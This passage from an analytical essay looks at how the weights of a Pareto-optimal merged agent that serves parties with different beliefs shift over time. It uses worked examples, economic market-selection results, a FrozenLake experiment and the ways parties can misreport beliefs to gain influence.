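Now let one party know from the start that the bias is 0.7, while the other begins with a uniform prior and learns. The informed party's probability for the record, divided by the learner's, is n + 1 times the chance of getting exactly k "yes" observations in n. For equal initial weights and a record with exactly 70% "yes", this gives:

| Observations | Learner's next forecast | Informed party's weight | Learner's weight |
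|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.667 | 74.6% | 25.4% |
| 100 | 0.696 | 89.8% | 10.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.6996 | 96.5% | 3.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.69996 | 98.9% | 1.1% |

The learner's forecasts become almost perfect, yet its weight keeps falling, roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations. Its average loss on the nth observation is about 1/(2n), so its total loss is about half the logarithm of n, which grows without limit. Every tenfold increase in the number of observations therefore adds about the same amount to the total. The weights also depend on chance. If only 65 of the first 100 observations are "yes", the informed party has 83% of the weight instead of 90%.

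Agreement about the near future is thus not enough to fix the weights. *Compatible Measures and Merging* shows that near-term forecasts can converge in many cases without absolute continuity, including when one party's prior is spread around the other's belief. This is the case for the learner and the informed party, who nearly agree about each next observation. But however long they watch, the informed party is certain that the long-run frequency is exactly 0.7, and the learner gives that zero probability.

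A theorem of Shizuo Kakutani, which QuantEcon explains, shows how quickly a disagreement must shrink for the weights to settle above zero. It applies to parties whose forecasts follow a fixed schedule regardless of what they observe. If the forecasts stay at least some fixed distance from 0 and 1, the squares of the gaps between them must have a finite sum. Suppose the true probability is 0.5 and one party always forecasts 0.5. If the other party's forecast for the nth observation is too high by 0.3/n, that party loses about 0.34 in log-odds in total, on average, and the weights settle. If its forecast is too high by 0.3/√n, its weight falls to zero even though its error also shrinks to zero.

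A drive that allows for more possibilities can lose weight for the same reason. Massari (2014), in *Market Selection in Large Economies... Its just a matter of Luck!*, uses a standard approximation in which a Bayesian learner loses about half of log n for every parameter it estimates. Suppose the food drive assumes that tracks are equally likely every morning and estimates one frequency. The safety drive allows for the possibility that tracks today make tracks tomorrow more likely, so it estimates two. If the mornings are independent, both drives learn to forecast correctly, but the safety drive's weight falls towards zero because it also had to learn that yesterday doesn't matter. Blume and Easley likewise find, in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), that markets select among Bayesian traders by the size of their parameter space.

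The simpler drive loses weight if its model is too simple. Suppose tracks have a probability of 60% after a morning with tracks and 40% after one without. Over a thousand mornings, the safety drive gains about 20 in log-odds by modeling this dependence and loses only about 3 for its extra parameter.

A learner can limit how much weight it loses by giving its rival's model some prior probability. If it puts 10% of its prior on a bias of exactly 0.7 and spreads the rest evenly, it gives every possible record at least a tenth of the probability that the informed party does. Starting from equal weights, its weight can never fall below one eleventh (about 9%). If the rival turns out to be wrong, reserving the 10% lowers the learner's log-odds by at most 0.11 compared with spreading the whole prior evenly. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) relies on the same property when it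 recommends a Bayesian mixture that includes the true environment, since the mixture's forecasts are then certain to merge with the truth. A party to a merger has to actually hold the 10% belief, though, because if it reports the belief only for protection, the merged agent will also use it to estimate what serves that party.

### When neither party is closer

Suppose the true probability of "yes" is 0.5, and one party always forecasts 0.6 while the other always forecasts 0.4. Their divergences are equal. Each "yes" multiplies the ratio of the first party's weight to the second's by 1.5, and each "no" divides it by 1.5. The log-odds therefore follow a *random walk*, moving up or down by the same amount with equal probability after each outcome.

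After many observations, one party has nearly all the weight most of the time, even though the random walk has no tendency to move in either direction. Its typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, and a net move of a few steps is enough to make the weights very unequal. The chance that both parties have at least 10% of the weight is 89% after 10 observations, 38% after 100 and 13% after 1,000.

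Neither party's loss is final, because with probability 1 the weights return to equality again and again, though the average wait for a return is infinite. Long spells of dominance are normal. By the *arcsine law* for random walks, one of the two parties has about a 41% chance of being ahead for at least nine tenths of a long run, counting either party. Blume and Easley's draft of *The Market Organism* says that the fraction of time a surviving trader spends with nearly all the wealth approaches a fixed positive number. This can't be right for two parties on a random walk, because the fraction never settles, however long the run.

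The same draft also covers ties among more than two traders. If they are equally patient, its analysis implies that each will repeatedly hold nearly everything. An agent that merged several equally inaccurate drives would serve one drive after another, on no fixed schedule.

Neither party expects the weights to wander. The one that says 0.6 is certain that "yes" will come up 60% of the time and that its own weight will approach 100%, and the other is just as certain of the reverse. The merged agent is also certain that the weights will converge, because it reasons as if one of the two models must be right, and the weights wander only because both are false.

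An exact tie is unlikely, but a near tie is hard to distinguish from one for a long time. If the true probability is 0.51, the party that says 0.6 gains an average of 0.008 per observation. Over a thousand observations, the expected gain is 8.1 and the standard deviation is 12.8, so the worse forecaster still has about a one in four chance of being ahead.

### When a party rules something out

B's weight fell gradually because B had ruled out only a long-run frequency, which no finite record can establish. If a drive were certain that tracks would appear every day, it would permanently lose all its weight on the first morning without them.

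A tiny but nonzero probability is far less dangerous. Suppose a party gives one in a million to an observation that its rival gives 50%. If the observation occurs, the party loses 13.1 in log-odds. If it then gained 0.082 per observation, it would recover the loss in about 160 observations.

If both parties gave zero probability to what happens, the formula for the weights divides zero by zero. Critch's condition for the best action then multiplies both parties' expected utilities by zero, so every action satisfies it, and Pareto optimality doesn't limit what the agent does from that point on. The parties would need to agree separately on a fallback policy.

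### The agent chooses its evidence

In the cases so far, the observations did not depend on the agent's actions. When they do, the weights can also stay the same because the agent never takes an action that would test the subagents' disagreement.

Suppose the drives agree about tracks and baskets, but the food drive believes that 5% of trips to the valley end in injury, the safety drive believes that 25% do, and neither ever revises its estimate. The near slope is safe, but foraging there gives no evidence about the valley. If the forager considers each morning separately, the valley is the better choice only if the food drive has more than 5/9 of the weight (about 56%). With equal weights, the forager stays on the slope every day, so the weights never change.

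Now suppose the food drive starts with 60% of the weight. The forager goes to the valley, and each safe trip multiplies the ratio of the food drive's weight to the safety drive's by 0.95/0.75, or about 1.27. An injury multiplies it by 0.05/0.25, or one fifth. If the forager is hurt on any of its first seven trips, the food drive falls below 56% and the forager never goes back. Even if the food drive is right about the risk, there is a 30% chance of an injury that early. The safety drive would then keep its weight despite being wrong, because the forager would stay away, as the safety drive prefers, and get no more evidence about the risk.

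A forager that planned for all thousand mornings would be more willing to explore. At equal weights, one trip to the valley lowers the weighted sum by only a quarter of a point, and if the trips show that the food drive is right, the forager could gain up to two points on every later morning. But looking ahead does not always prevent the trap. In *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, Loertscher and McLennan (2020) study a single decision-maker who chooses from a continuous range of actions, one of which reveals nothing. As the decision-maker's beliefs approach the point where that action is best, the chosen actions become less informative and learning slows. They prove that beliefs can get stuck there with positive probability, even if the decision-maker cares somewhat about the future. Because the merged agent treats its weights as beliefs about the hidden coin, they can get stuck in the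 same way.

The forager's actions can also affect which drive ends up with more weight. Suppose the food drive forecasts well only in the valley and the safety drive only on the slope. Where a drive forecasts well, it gives "yes" its true probability of 0.7, and elsewhere it gives 0.5. The forager goes to the valley whenever the food drive has more than half the weight, and otherwise to the slope. Whichever drive gets ahead early then sends the forager to the place where it forecasts better. Its lead tends to grow, so early luck can settle the outcome permanently.

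If each drive is instead the better forecaster in the place the other prefers, the weights are pulled in the opposite direction. Whenever the food drive leads, the forager goes to the valley, where the safety drive gains an average of 0.082 per morning. On the slope, the food drive gains as much. The weights fluctuate around the point where the forager switches places, and on most days both drives have more than 10%. Neither drive learns anything, and each is wrong about one of the two places, but the compromise lasts because the forager keeps returning to the place where the drive that is behind forecasts better.

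## What economics found about who survives

Economists had a closely related formula decades before Critch. In their version, the parties divide goods, such as a harvest, and each party cares only about its own share. Suppose a planner maximises a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, using each party's own beliefs. Blume and Easley start from the condition that, after any record of observations, this product is the same for every party:

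initial weight × βᵗ × probability the party gave to the record × marginal utility

Here t is the number of days so far, and β is the party's *discount factor*, the value it puts on tomorrow's utility relative to today's. *Marginal utility* is the extra utility a party would get from a slightly larger share. If the product were higher for one party, the planner could raise the weighted sum by giving that party a little more. For two equally patient parties, βᵗ cancels, which leaves

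u₁′ / u₂′ = (w₂ / w₁) × P₂(record) / P₁(record)

The ratio of marginal utilities therefore moves with the likelihood ratio. The better forecaster ends up with a lower marginal utility, and so a larger share of the harvest.

### Syndicates

The idea goes back at least to Robert Wilson's *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (1967), which derived a Pareto-optimal way for a group to pay itself dividends over time. The paper showed that the group acts like one individual whose probabilities and attitude to risk combine those of its members. In 1968 Wilson turned this into a theory of *syndicates*, groups whose members share risks Pareto-optimally and may hold different beliefs.

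*Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1981) gives an example of a syndicate whose two members have logarithmic utility. The state of the world is a number s between 0 and 1. One member considers all numbers equally likely, with a density of 1, and the other considers higher numbers more likely, with a density of 2s. They split any payoff in the ratio 1 to 2s, the ratio of the densities they assigned to the state that occurred. If s is 0.75, they split the payoff 40 to 60. When the syndicate chooses between joint projects, it acts like one person with logarithmic utility whose beliefs are the average of the two members' beliefs.

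This does not contradict Mongin's impossibility theorem, because the imagined person's utility depends only on the total payoff, while the split between the members varies with the state.

Most syndicates can't be described by a single probability distribution and utility function. A pair can't, for example, if one member's utility is the square root of its share instead of the logarithm. Wilson thought that a group with differing beliefs acts like one person only if each member's share rises linearly with the total. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, showed that linear sharing is sufficient but not necessary. Gollier (2003), in *Who should we believe?*, shows that the group's beliefs generally depend on its wealth. Members who tolerate more risk have more influence on those beliefs, and a member whom the others fully insure should have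 none. Averaging the members' probabilities, as Dai suggested in 2008, is efficient in this setting only if everyone has logarithmic utility.

Critch's survey of related work covers Harsanyi and bargaining theory but not syndicates or markets. His theorem is more general than the economists' condition, which assumes that the parties divide goods, add up utility day by day, and observe events that no one can influence. In Critch's setting, the parties can care about the same outcome, such as whether a forest survives, their utility can depend on the whole sequence of states, and the single agent acting for them influences what it observes. The theorem also doesn't require marginal utilities, so it covers all-or-nothing choices.

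### From weight to share

A party's share of the goods depends on its weight and on how fast its marginal utility falls as its share grows. Economists often describe the latter with a constant called *relative risk aversion*, γ. Doubling a party's share halves its marginal utility if γ is 1, which is the logarithmic case, and cuts it to an eighth if γ is 3. If two parties are equally risk-averse, the planner's condition gives

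share₁ / share₂ = (weight₁ / weight₂)^(1/γ)

Majumdar (2026), in *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs*, derives the same relation for two investors, whose consumption ratio moves with the likelihood ratio raised to the power 1/γ. With logarithmic utility, a party's share equals its weight, as in the earlier harvest example. With γ = 3, a party with a weight of 92% gets a share of only about 69%, because the ratio of the weights is 11.5 to 1 and the ratio of the shares is its cube root, about 2.26 to 1.

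Take A and B again, who always give "yes" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5. If they start with equal weights and 70% of the observations are "yes", A does as follows:

| Observations | A's weight, and its share if γ = 1 | A's share if γ = 0.5 | A's share if γ = 3 | Choice among the three fixed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 84% | 57% | Compromise |
| 30 | 92% | 99% | 69% | A's favourite |
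| 100 | 99.97% | Over 99.99% | 94% | A's favourite |

The last column uses the earlier choice between a compromise worth 7 to each party and an outcome worth 10 to one and nothing to the other. A and B each get 7 until B's weight falls below 30%, after which A gets 10 and B gets nothing.

When the goods are divisible, risk aversion slows B's decline but does not stop it. B's share falls to 1% after about 56 observations if γ is 1, and after about 168 if γ is 3. Blume and Easley find that the shape of the parties' utility functions does not affect who survives, provided that marginal utility grows without limit as a share shrinks to zero. A party with such a utility function always receives something, though perhaps very little.

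Their result also requires the total amount of goods to stay within bounds. Suppose two parties have equal, constant weights, but γ is 1 for one and 3 for the other. If their merger would split two baskets evenly, it would give the less risk-averse party eight baskets out of ten, and 1,000 out of 1,010. So a merger with Harsanyi's fixed weights can come to spend nearly everything on one party as it grows richer.

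### Patience against accuracy

A market can produce the planner's allocation without anyone building a merged agent. Markets are *complete* if traders can buy, for every possible event, a claim that pays only if that event happens. In complete markets, competitive trading leads to a Pareto-optimal allocation, so the planner's condition holds for some set of weights.

The *market selection hypothesis* is the idea that markets shift wealth to the traders with the most accurate beliefs, until prices reflect those beliefs. *Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) traces it to Armen Alchian in 1950 and Milton Friedman in 1953, although Blume and Easley think Friedman is credited by mistake. According to *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000), Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that if all traders save the same fraction of their wealth, those who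 maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth end up with everything. If nobody follows that rule, the best forecasters need not win. Sandroni let the traders choose how much to save, and found that accurate forecasters prosper as long as everyone is equally patient.

When patience differs, Blume and Easley combine it with accuracy in a *survival index*:

log β − D

where D is the KL divergence of the party's forecasts from the truth. A party vanishes if any rival has a higher index. For discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95, the logarithms are about −0.010 and −0.051. The patient party can therefore be worse by up to 0.041 per observation and still survive, and anywhere below that limit it is the more accurate party that vanishes.

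Suppose the true probability of "yes" is 0.7 and the impatient party knows it. The patient party wins if it always predicts 0.57 but loses if it always predicts 0.55. B, who predicts 0.5, falls behind an accurate party by an average of 0.082 in log score per observation. With a discount factor of 0.99, B would outlast that party only if the party's discount factor were below about 0.91.

Errors in opposite directions do not cancel. Majumdar studies an investor who is sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic, and shows that her share vanishes if the sum of her squared errors grows without limit. For example, suppose the true probability is 0.5. A party that alternates between 0.6 and 0.4 is right on average, but over a thousand mornings it still loses about 20 in log-odds to a party that always says 0.5.

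In a merger, Critch's weights would not show the effect of patience, because the utility functions already include discounting. Two drives could have identical beliefs and constant weights, and the patient one would still end up with nearly all of the harvest. Both might gladly agree to this. For example, suppose they have logarithmic utility and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95, and we scale each drive's utility so that its daily discount weights add up to 1. If the merger weights the two drives equally, the impatient drive starts with five sixths of the harvest and falls below half after about 39 days. Each drive prefers this to a permanent even split.

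Even a party that ties for the highest index may get little. Suppose the true probability of "yes" is 0.5, and two parties with discount factors of 0.99 always put it at 0.6 and 0.4. A third party that always gives the correct probability ties with them if its discount factor is about 0.97. The party that says 0.6 has most of the harvest whenever "yes" has been unusually common, and the party that says 0.4 has most of it whenever "no" has. The accurate party has a sizeable share only while the two answers have been nearly equally common, and Blume and Easley show that the fraction of days on which this happens falls to zero. With more than three possible observations per day, the share of a party whose beliefs lie strictly between those of its equally fit rivals would itself fall to zero.

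### Learners in competition

Blume and Easley found that, among Bayesian learners, markets favour those with fewer parameters to estimate. In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) extend the comparison to non-Bayesian learners. They measure a trader's *regret*, which is how far its total log score falls short of the score of the best single forecast chosen with hindsight. A trader survives if and only if its regret never exceeds any rival's by more than some constant.

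Survival is a demanding standard. Computer scientists usually count a learner as successful if its average regret per step goes to zero, but such a learner still loses everything to a Bayesian who starts with a short list of hypotheses that includes the truth.

But if every hypothesis on a short list is slightly wrong, the Bayesian incurs a fixed loss on every observation and eventually loses nearly all its weight to any learner that does reach the truth. This can take a long time. If the true probability is 0.7 and one party is certain that it is 0.69, a learner with a uniform prior typically needs about 20,000 observations to overtake that party. After the forager's thousand mornings, the mistaken party would still have about 96% of the weight.

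Errors in updating are harmful too. Easley and colleagues consider a Bayesian who makes small random errors in how it weighs its old beliefs against new data. The errors average zero, but its beliefs never settle, so it also incurs a loss on every observation and eventually vanishes. Any drive that updates only approximately would be at risk from one that updates more exactly.

In the same paper, Easley and colleagues warn about sudden changes in the world. Suppose a leopard moves into the valley after 500 mornings without one. By then the food drive has so much evidence against a leopard that it needs about 370 mornings of new evidence to consider one as likely as not. If it had never let the leopard's probability fall below one in a thousand, it would need about nine. Easley and colleagues propose a modified version of Bayes' rule that keeps the probabilities of unlikely hypotheses from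 falling too low. In a stable world, the modified rule's regret stays bounded. After a shift between known hypotheses, its regret grows only with the logarithm of time, while the ordinary rule's regret can grow at a constant rate.

### When accuracy does not win

When markets are incomplete, traders with accurate beliefs may lose, and the shape of traders' utility functions can affect who survives. Blume and Easley mention a case in which an over-optimistic trader saves too much and comes to dominate.

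A simple version has two farmers who start with equal stores of seed. Each year they eat some and sow the rest, and each seed sown yields 1.21 seeds in a good year and 0.81 in a bad one. Half of all years are good. One farmer knows this, and the other believes 70% are. Both have a discount factor of 0.95 and γ = 0.5, and they cannot bet with each other. The accurate farmer does best to sow about 90% of his seed each year, while the optimist sows about 98%. After 30 years, the optimist has over ten times as much seed. If they had logarithmic utility, both would sow 95% and their stores would stay equal.

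If the two farmers can instead bet freely on the weather, starting from equal consumption, then after 15 good years and 15 bad ones the optimist would eat about half a percent of what the two eat together. A merged agent is in the same situation as these farmers if its policy can divide the goods differently after every history, because it can then place all the bets for the parties. Drives that pool only some of their resources, or that cannot make their shares depend on what happens, are closer to the farmers who cannot bet.

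When there are very many parties, lucky ones can displace accurate ones. Massari uses an urn that starts with one red ball and one white ball. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. Skilled traders see the contents before each draw, so they always know the chance of red. Each unskilled trader believes in one fixed frequency, and together they cover every frequency from 0 to 1. All of them are wrong, but the proportion of red balls settles down over time, and a few happen to have picked a frequency close to where it settles. If γ is below 1, the unskilled traders as a group end up with everything. Each one thinks that prices are mistaken and expects to profit, so as a group they save more than the skilled traders. In an earlier draft, Massari finds that in a similar economy both groups survive if γ is 1 and the skilled traders take over if it is higher.

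The result requires infinitely many types of trader, which no mind or coalition has. Massari defends the assumption as an approximation for markets with many similar strategies and too little time to tell them apart. The same approximation might apply to a mind with many small drives.

Other exceptions come from changing the assumptions about how traders behave. According to Majumdar, Borovička showed in 2020 that an investor with less accurate beliefs can dominate under preferences that treat risk and the timing of consumption separately. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) uses a rule borrowed from evolutionary biology to model how strategies spread or shrink. In this model, whether less rational traders persist depends on how the types of trader affect one another and on differences in the frictions they face. The model is more relevant to markets than to mergers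 because it does not start from a Pareto-optimal agreement.

Even when a market selects the single most accurate agent, it loses what it could have gained by averaging opposite biases, as *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out. If the true probability is 0.52 and two equally patient parties always say 0.6 and 0.4, the party that says 0.6 takes over in the long run. An even average of their forecasts would be 0.5, and its loss per observation would be about a sixteenth of that party's.

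## What the losing party sees and can do

A party that knows the agreed policy and sees what the agent observes can track its own decline by working out at every step what it can still expect to get. Desai, Critch and Russell's NeurIPS paper estimates these expectations for a simulated agent that serves two parties with different beliefs.

### A merged agent on a frozen lake

The agent moves around FrozenLake, a small grid on which researchers test learning programs. It can step north, south, east or west, and earns a reward when it reaches a goal. Desai and colleagues gave the grid two kinds of goal. Party 1 values only goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. Party 2 values only goal 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 0.2 probability of putting the agent on a neighbouring square it did not choose. The agent always knows its position, so it only has to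 infer which side the imaginary coin landed on.

They found the policy using point-based value iteration, which works out the best plan for a sample of possible beliefs, here 331, and extends the result to the beliefs in between. They then ran the same policy in two worlds.

In the first world, every move succeeded. The agent set off towards goal 2 in the top right corner. Party 1 had given each success a probability of 1 and party 2 had given it 0.8, so each success multiplied the ratio of party 1's weight to party 2's by 1.25. Eight successes raised the ratio about sixfold, and at frame 9 the agent turned downward towards goal 1. The main text doesn't give the starting weights, but if party 1 had started with 25% of the weight, it would have had about 67% by then.

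In the second world, the ice was slippery, and the agent slipped on its first move. Party 1 had ruled this out, so its weight fell to zero at once and the agent went to goal 2.

Every step on the lake tests the disagreement, whichever goal the agent is heading for, so the agent can't get stuck as the forager can on the near slope. But by party 2's own model, the chance of eight successes in a row on slippery ice is still 0.8⁸, or about 17%. Party 2 could therefore have known from the start that the agent might turn away from goal 2 even if party 2 was right about the ice.

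Desai and colleagues estimated how the losing party would judge its prospects at each point in both runs. From each combination of position and weights, they simulated the rest of the trip 100 times in the world as the loser believed it to be, and averaged the loser's rewards. In the slippery world, party 1's expectations collapsed with the first slip. In the other world, party 2 still expected a good chance of reaching goal 2 until frame 9, and its expectations fell sharply only when the agent changed course.

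Party 2 had been losing weight since the first move, but until the turn this made little difference to what it expected to get. Even after the turn, it had some reason for hope, since a single slip would have given it all the weight. Under its own model, the chance of at least one slip is 67% over five moves but only 20% over one. Its prospects worsened as the agent approached goal 1 and had fewer moves left in which to slip.

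The simulations for party 1 rest on the odd assumption that it still believes the ice is firm after watching the agent slip. A person would probably admit the mistake, but wouldn't regain any weight by doing so.

The experiment consists of two runs on one small grid, so it demonstrates the theorem more than it tests it. The simulated parties also can't act on their disappointment, though real ones might. Desai and colleagues ran the simulations because losing parties "may be tempted to end cooperation".

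### Why the loser can't just renegotiate

A losing party could ask for new terms, but the other party has no reason to agree, since the rest of the policy is still Pareto optimal at the current weights. In the two-cake example, Bob would gain from a reset after a red first cake, but Alice and the robot would object. Bob therefore needs a way to force the change, such as a threat to leave.

Critch's main example is a pair of nations that might share a powerful AI system. If they can't agree, they may race to build separate systems, which would leave each less time to make its system safe. But once the shared system has gathered some evidence, a nation with a low weight may again prefer a system of its own. Critch and Russell briefly acknowledge this problem. They say that contracts that settle bets could make negotiations more successful, provided the parties are still willing to uphold the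 contracts afterward.

The power to leave can do harm even if nobody uses it. Return to the single cake, and suppose that once the robot has seen the colour, either owner can call off the deal and take a fallback. To keep both of them in, the robot has to offer each at least as much as the fallback is worth:

| Value of leaving | What the robot does with a red cake | Each owner expects beforehand |
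|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives Alice the whole cake | 27.0 |
| 12 | Splits it with probability 60%, otherwise gives it all to Alice | 22.8 |
| 20 | Splits it | 20.0 |

The same is true for a green cake, with the names exchanged. The middle row assumes that the owners decide whether to leave before the robot draws its lottery.

A fallback helps Bob if the cake turns out red. Before the owners know the colour, however, each point of fallback lowers both owners' expected utility by 0.35 points, because it limits how much either can stake. If both can leave with 20, they can't bet at all. Both would therefore benefit from making it harder to leave. Dai's 2008 proposal would do this, because its two AI systems hand over everything they own to the system they build.

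### Weight for those who could leave

In the middle row, the likelihood ratio alone would leave Bob with a weight of one tenth after a red cake. His weight has to be one third, the lowest at which the robot will split the cake, only because he could walk out.

Economists have studied this effect on its own, among people who share the same beliefs, so that no one gains weight by forecasting better. Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, considers two people whose incomes fluctuate but always add up to the same total. They can insure each other, but either can stop at any time, after which each lives on their own income permanently. If they could commit to staying, their weights would be fixed and each would consume the same amount every day. Since they can't, someone with a high income today may prefer to keep it and leave. The efficient way to keep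 that person in the arrangement is to give them more now and promise them more later, which amounts to raising their weight. When neither is tempted to leave, the weights don't change.

Whether these weights settle depends on how patient people are. Suppose each person's income is 0 or 1 with equal probability, utility is the square root of consumption, and tomorrow's utility counts half as much as today's. An equal split is worth 1.41 to each person, but someone who has just received 1 can get 1.50 by leaving, so the arrangement fails. If tomorrow counts 60% as much as today, the equal split is worth 1.77 and leaving is worth 1.75, so it holds. Kocherlakota proves that if some fixed split can hold, every efficient arrangement approaches one, and the inability to commit stops mattering. Otherwise the split keeps changing forever, and its long-run pattern doesn't depend on where it started.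 The published article, *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1996), likewise finds that incomplete sharing is always inefficient in the long run for sufficiently patient people and always efficient for less patient ones.

Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, state the rule for two households in general form. Each possible pair of incomes has a range of ratios between the households' marginal utilities at which neither would break the agreement. The current ratio stays the same if it is inside that range and otherwise moves to the nearest end. They tested the model on data from three Indian villages, where families help each other through bad years without enforceable contracts. The model predicted consumption better than one with full sharing, and it explained how consumption responds to changes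 in income. It was less successful at explaining differences in average consumption between households, since wealthier households consumed less than it predicted.

The possibility of leaving also undermines Critch's use of Bellman's principle. A promise about tomorrow may keep a party from leaving today, and the agent has to honour it tomorrow even if a different choice would then look better. Marcet and Marimon (2019), in *Recursive Contracts*, show that the usual Bellman equation fails for a broad class of problems like this. They fix this by adding a variable that records earlier commitments and serves as the weights in the objective for the remaining time. The theorem therefore can't carry over unchanged to parties that are free to leave, though a version with such a record might.

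### Different beliefs and the freedom to leave

*Short-Term Momentum and Long-Term Reversal of Returns under Limited Enforceability* (Beker and Espino, 2015) combines the two influences in a model of the stock market. The weights follow the likelihood ratio as long as both parties want to stay. If a party's weight would fall below the minimum it needs to stay, the party gets that minimum instead.

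This has a large effect in the long run. Suppose again that A and B always give "yes" probabilities of 70% and 50%, and that A is right. B's weight would normally shrink towards zero. If B would leave once its weight fell below 20%, its weight stops falling at 20%. One "no" then raises it to 29%, a second raises it to 41%, and a run of "yes" observations brings it back to 20%. Each time B's weight reaches this minimum, its earlier mistakes stop counting, because the next "no" raises its weight by the same amount however badly it had forecast.

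In Beker and Espino's model, the minimum varies with the state of the economy. They prove that, for two parties with a large class of fixed beliefs, the weights approach a stable long-run pattern in which both parties keep some weight, so accurate traders don't drive out the others. Cao (2018), in *Speculation and Financial Wealth Distribution Under Belief Heterogeneity*, also finds that people with incorrect beliefs always survive if they can't pledge their future non-financial wealth, because they can't gamble it away. Where markets are especially incomplete, over-optimistic people may even prosper from speculation.

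So a compromise between parties with different beliefs can last because neither fully trusts the other to stay. The drawback, as with Alice and Bob, is that the parties can't stake everything they would like to. The protection also depends on a party having an alternative to the compromise. A nation can build its own AI system, but a food drive presumably can't find another forager, so its weight has no such minimum.

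### Lying about beliefs

A party can also improve its position before the agent starts. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and honestly report their beliefs about the colour of the cake, each expects 27. Suppose Alice reports a 50% chance of red instead of her real 90%, and the robot takes her at her word:

| | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's reported probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob's probability | 0.1 | 0.9 |
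| Alice's new weight | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| What the robot does | Gives Alice the whole cake | Splits the cake |

By her real beliefs, Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29. Bob expects 0.9 × 20 = 18, less than the 20 he would get from always splitting, so he would not have signed if he had known.

The lie works because an honest report gives Alice more weight than she needs after red and too little after green. Her weight after red would be 0.9, though two thirds is enough to get the whole cake. After green it would be only 0.1, and she needs a third to get half. Claiming to be less sure lowers her weight after red, but not below two thirds, and raises it enough after green to get her half the cake. Any report between 20% and 55% has the same effect, and the robot can't detect the lie, because either colour is possible whether she believes 50% or 90%.

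Bob can use the same trick. If each owner can either be honest or report 50%, they expect the following:

| | Bob is honest | Bob reports 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | Alice 27, Bob 27 | Alice 18, Bob 29 |
| Alice reports 50% | Alice 29, Bob 18 | Alice 20, Bob 20 |

Each owner does better by reporting 50%, whatever the other does. If both do so, their reports agree, the weights stay equal, the robot splits the cake, and the owners lose the entire gain from betting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both owners end up worse off when each makes the choice that is individually best.

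If the owners could report any probabilities they liked, one pair of reports would preserve the bet. Each owner would have to misstate their belief and report a probability of exactly two thirds for their own colour. Splitting the cake would then tie with giving it to the owner whose colour came up. If the robot breaks such ties in favour of the bet, each owner expects 27 and neither can gain by changing their report. But this depends on an exact tie, which would disappear if half a cake were worth 21 instead of 20.

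A lie about the colour has no side effects for Alice, because she likes red and green cake equally. In other cases a false report can hurt the party that makes it, because the agent also uses the report to judge what serves that party. Critch warns that parties may exploit this by misreporting their beliefs to exaggerate how much the agent's decisions affect them.

On the forager's first morning, for example, the safety drive believes that a leopard would injure the forager on half of its trips to the valley. Suppose the drives start with equal weights and the safety drive reports two thirds instead. After a morning without tracks, the valley scores about 7.5 instead of 7.8, just below the near slope's 7.6, so the forager stays on the slope whether or not there are tracks. By its real beliefs, the safety drive expects 10 instead of 8.6, while the food drive gets 6 instead of 7.7. This lie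 is even safer than Alice's because the forager never goes to the valley and so never observes how often leopards attack.

A party can also mislead by keeping quiet. Suppose Alice has secretly looked at the cake and knows it is red. If she tells Bob and he believes her, they no longer disagree, and with equal weights the robot splits the cake. If she keeps this secret and still reports 90%, she is certain to get all of it. Bob couldn't persuade her to tell him by offering her more weight, because she can't get more than the whole cake. His best protection is to ask himself why she is so confident, and to refuse the bet if he suspects she has looked.

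Critch's assumption of common knowledge excludes such cases. He doesn't regard this as realistic, and he lists six problems to solve before real parties could rely on his framework, in what he judges to be increasing order of difficulty:

- Where the weights select a flat edge, some of its points may be worse for a party than its fallback.
- The parties may want one exact point on that edge, for the sake of fairness, for example.
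- One party may have evidence that the other lacks. Each could state its beliefs as a function of the other's and look for a pair that fits together, but there may be several such pairs.
- People can't write down their full beliefs and utility functions, so the machine has to learn them. People who know this may change their behaviour in order to teach it.
- Whatever method the machine uses to learn beliefs and utilities may tempt the parties to misrepresent them.
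- The machine is part of the world it acts in, and others may be able to copy or simulate it. Without a theory that covers this, the parties might unwittingly choose a policy that leaves it open to extortion.

For the fifth problem, Critch recommends starting from economists' work on *incentive compatibility*, the design of procedures in which honesty is each participant's best choice. In a discouraging result from 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and either might value the item more, no voluntary procedure without outside money can both keep them honest and ensure that every worthwhile trade takes place. Parties with private beliefs may face a similar limit and have to forgo some profitable bets to keep their reports honest.

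## Whether the drives of one agent hold separate beliefs

Two nations that share an AI system will probably disagree about what it will observe, but it is less obvious that two drives of one forager would. The drives' weights can settle, wander or decay only if the drives make different predictions. If their predictions are the same, the weights stay fixed, however much their goals differ.

### One pair of eyes

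The forager has one pair of eyes, one memory of past mornings and, on the simplest view, one model of the valley. Both drives use that model's forecasts and differ only in how they score the outcomes, so they have no difference in belief to bet on.

This simple view is hard to test from behaviour, because a drive that doesn't care about a danger looks much like one that doesn't believe in it. Suppose the forager enters the valley when the true chance of injury is 30%. With equal weights, it would go only if it put the risk below 20%, so an optimistic food drive might have taken over its beliefs. But a forager with one correct estimate would make the same trip if food had more than 60% of the weight.

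Aumann's 1976 theorem is another reason to expect agreement. If two parties share a prior and their current probabilities are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal, even if the parties have seen different evidence.

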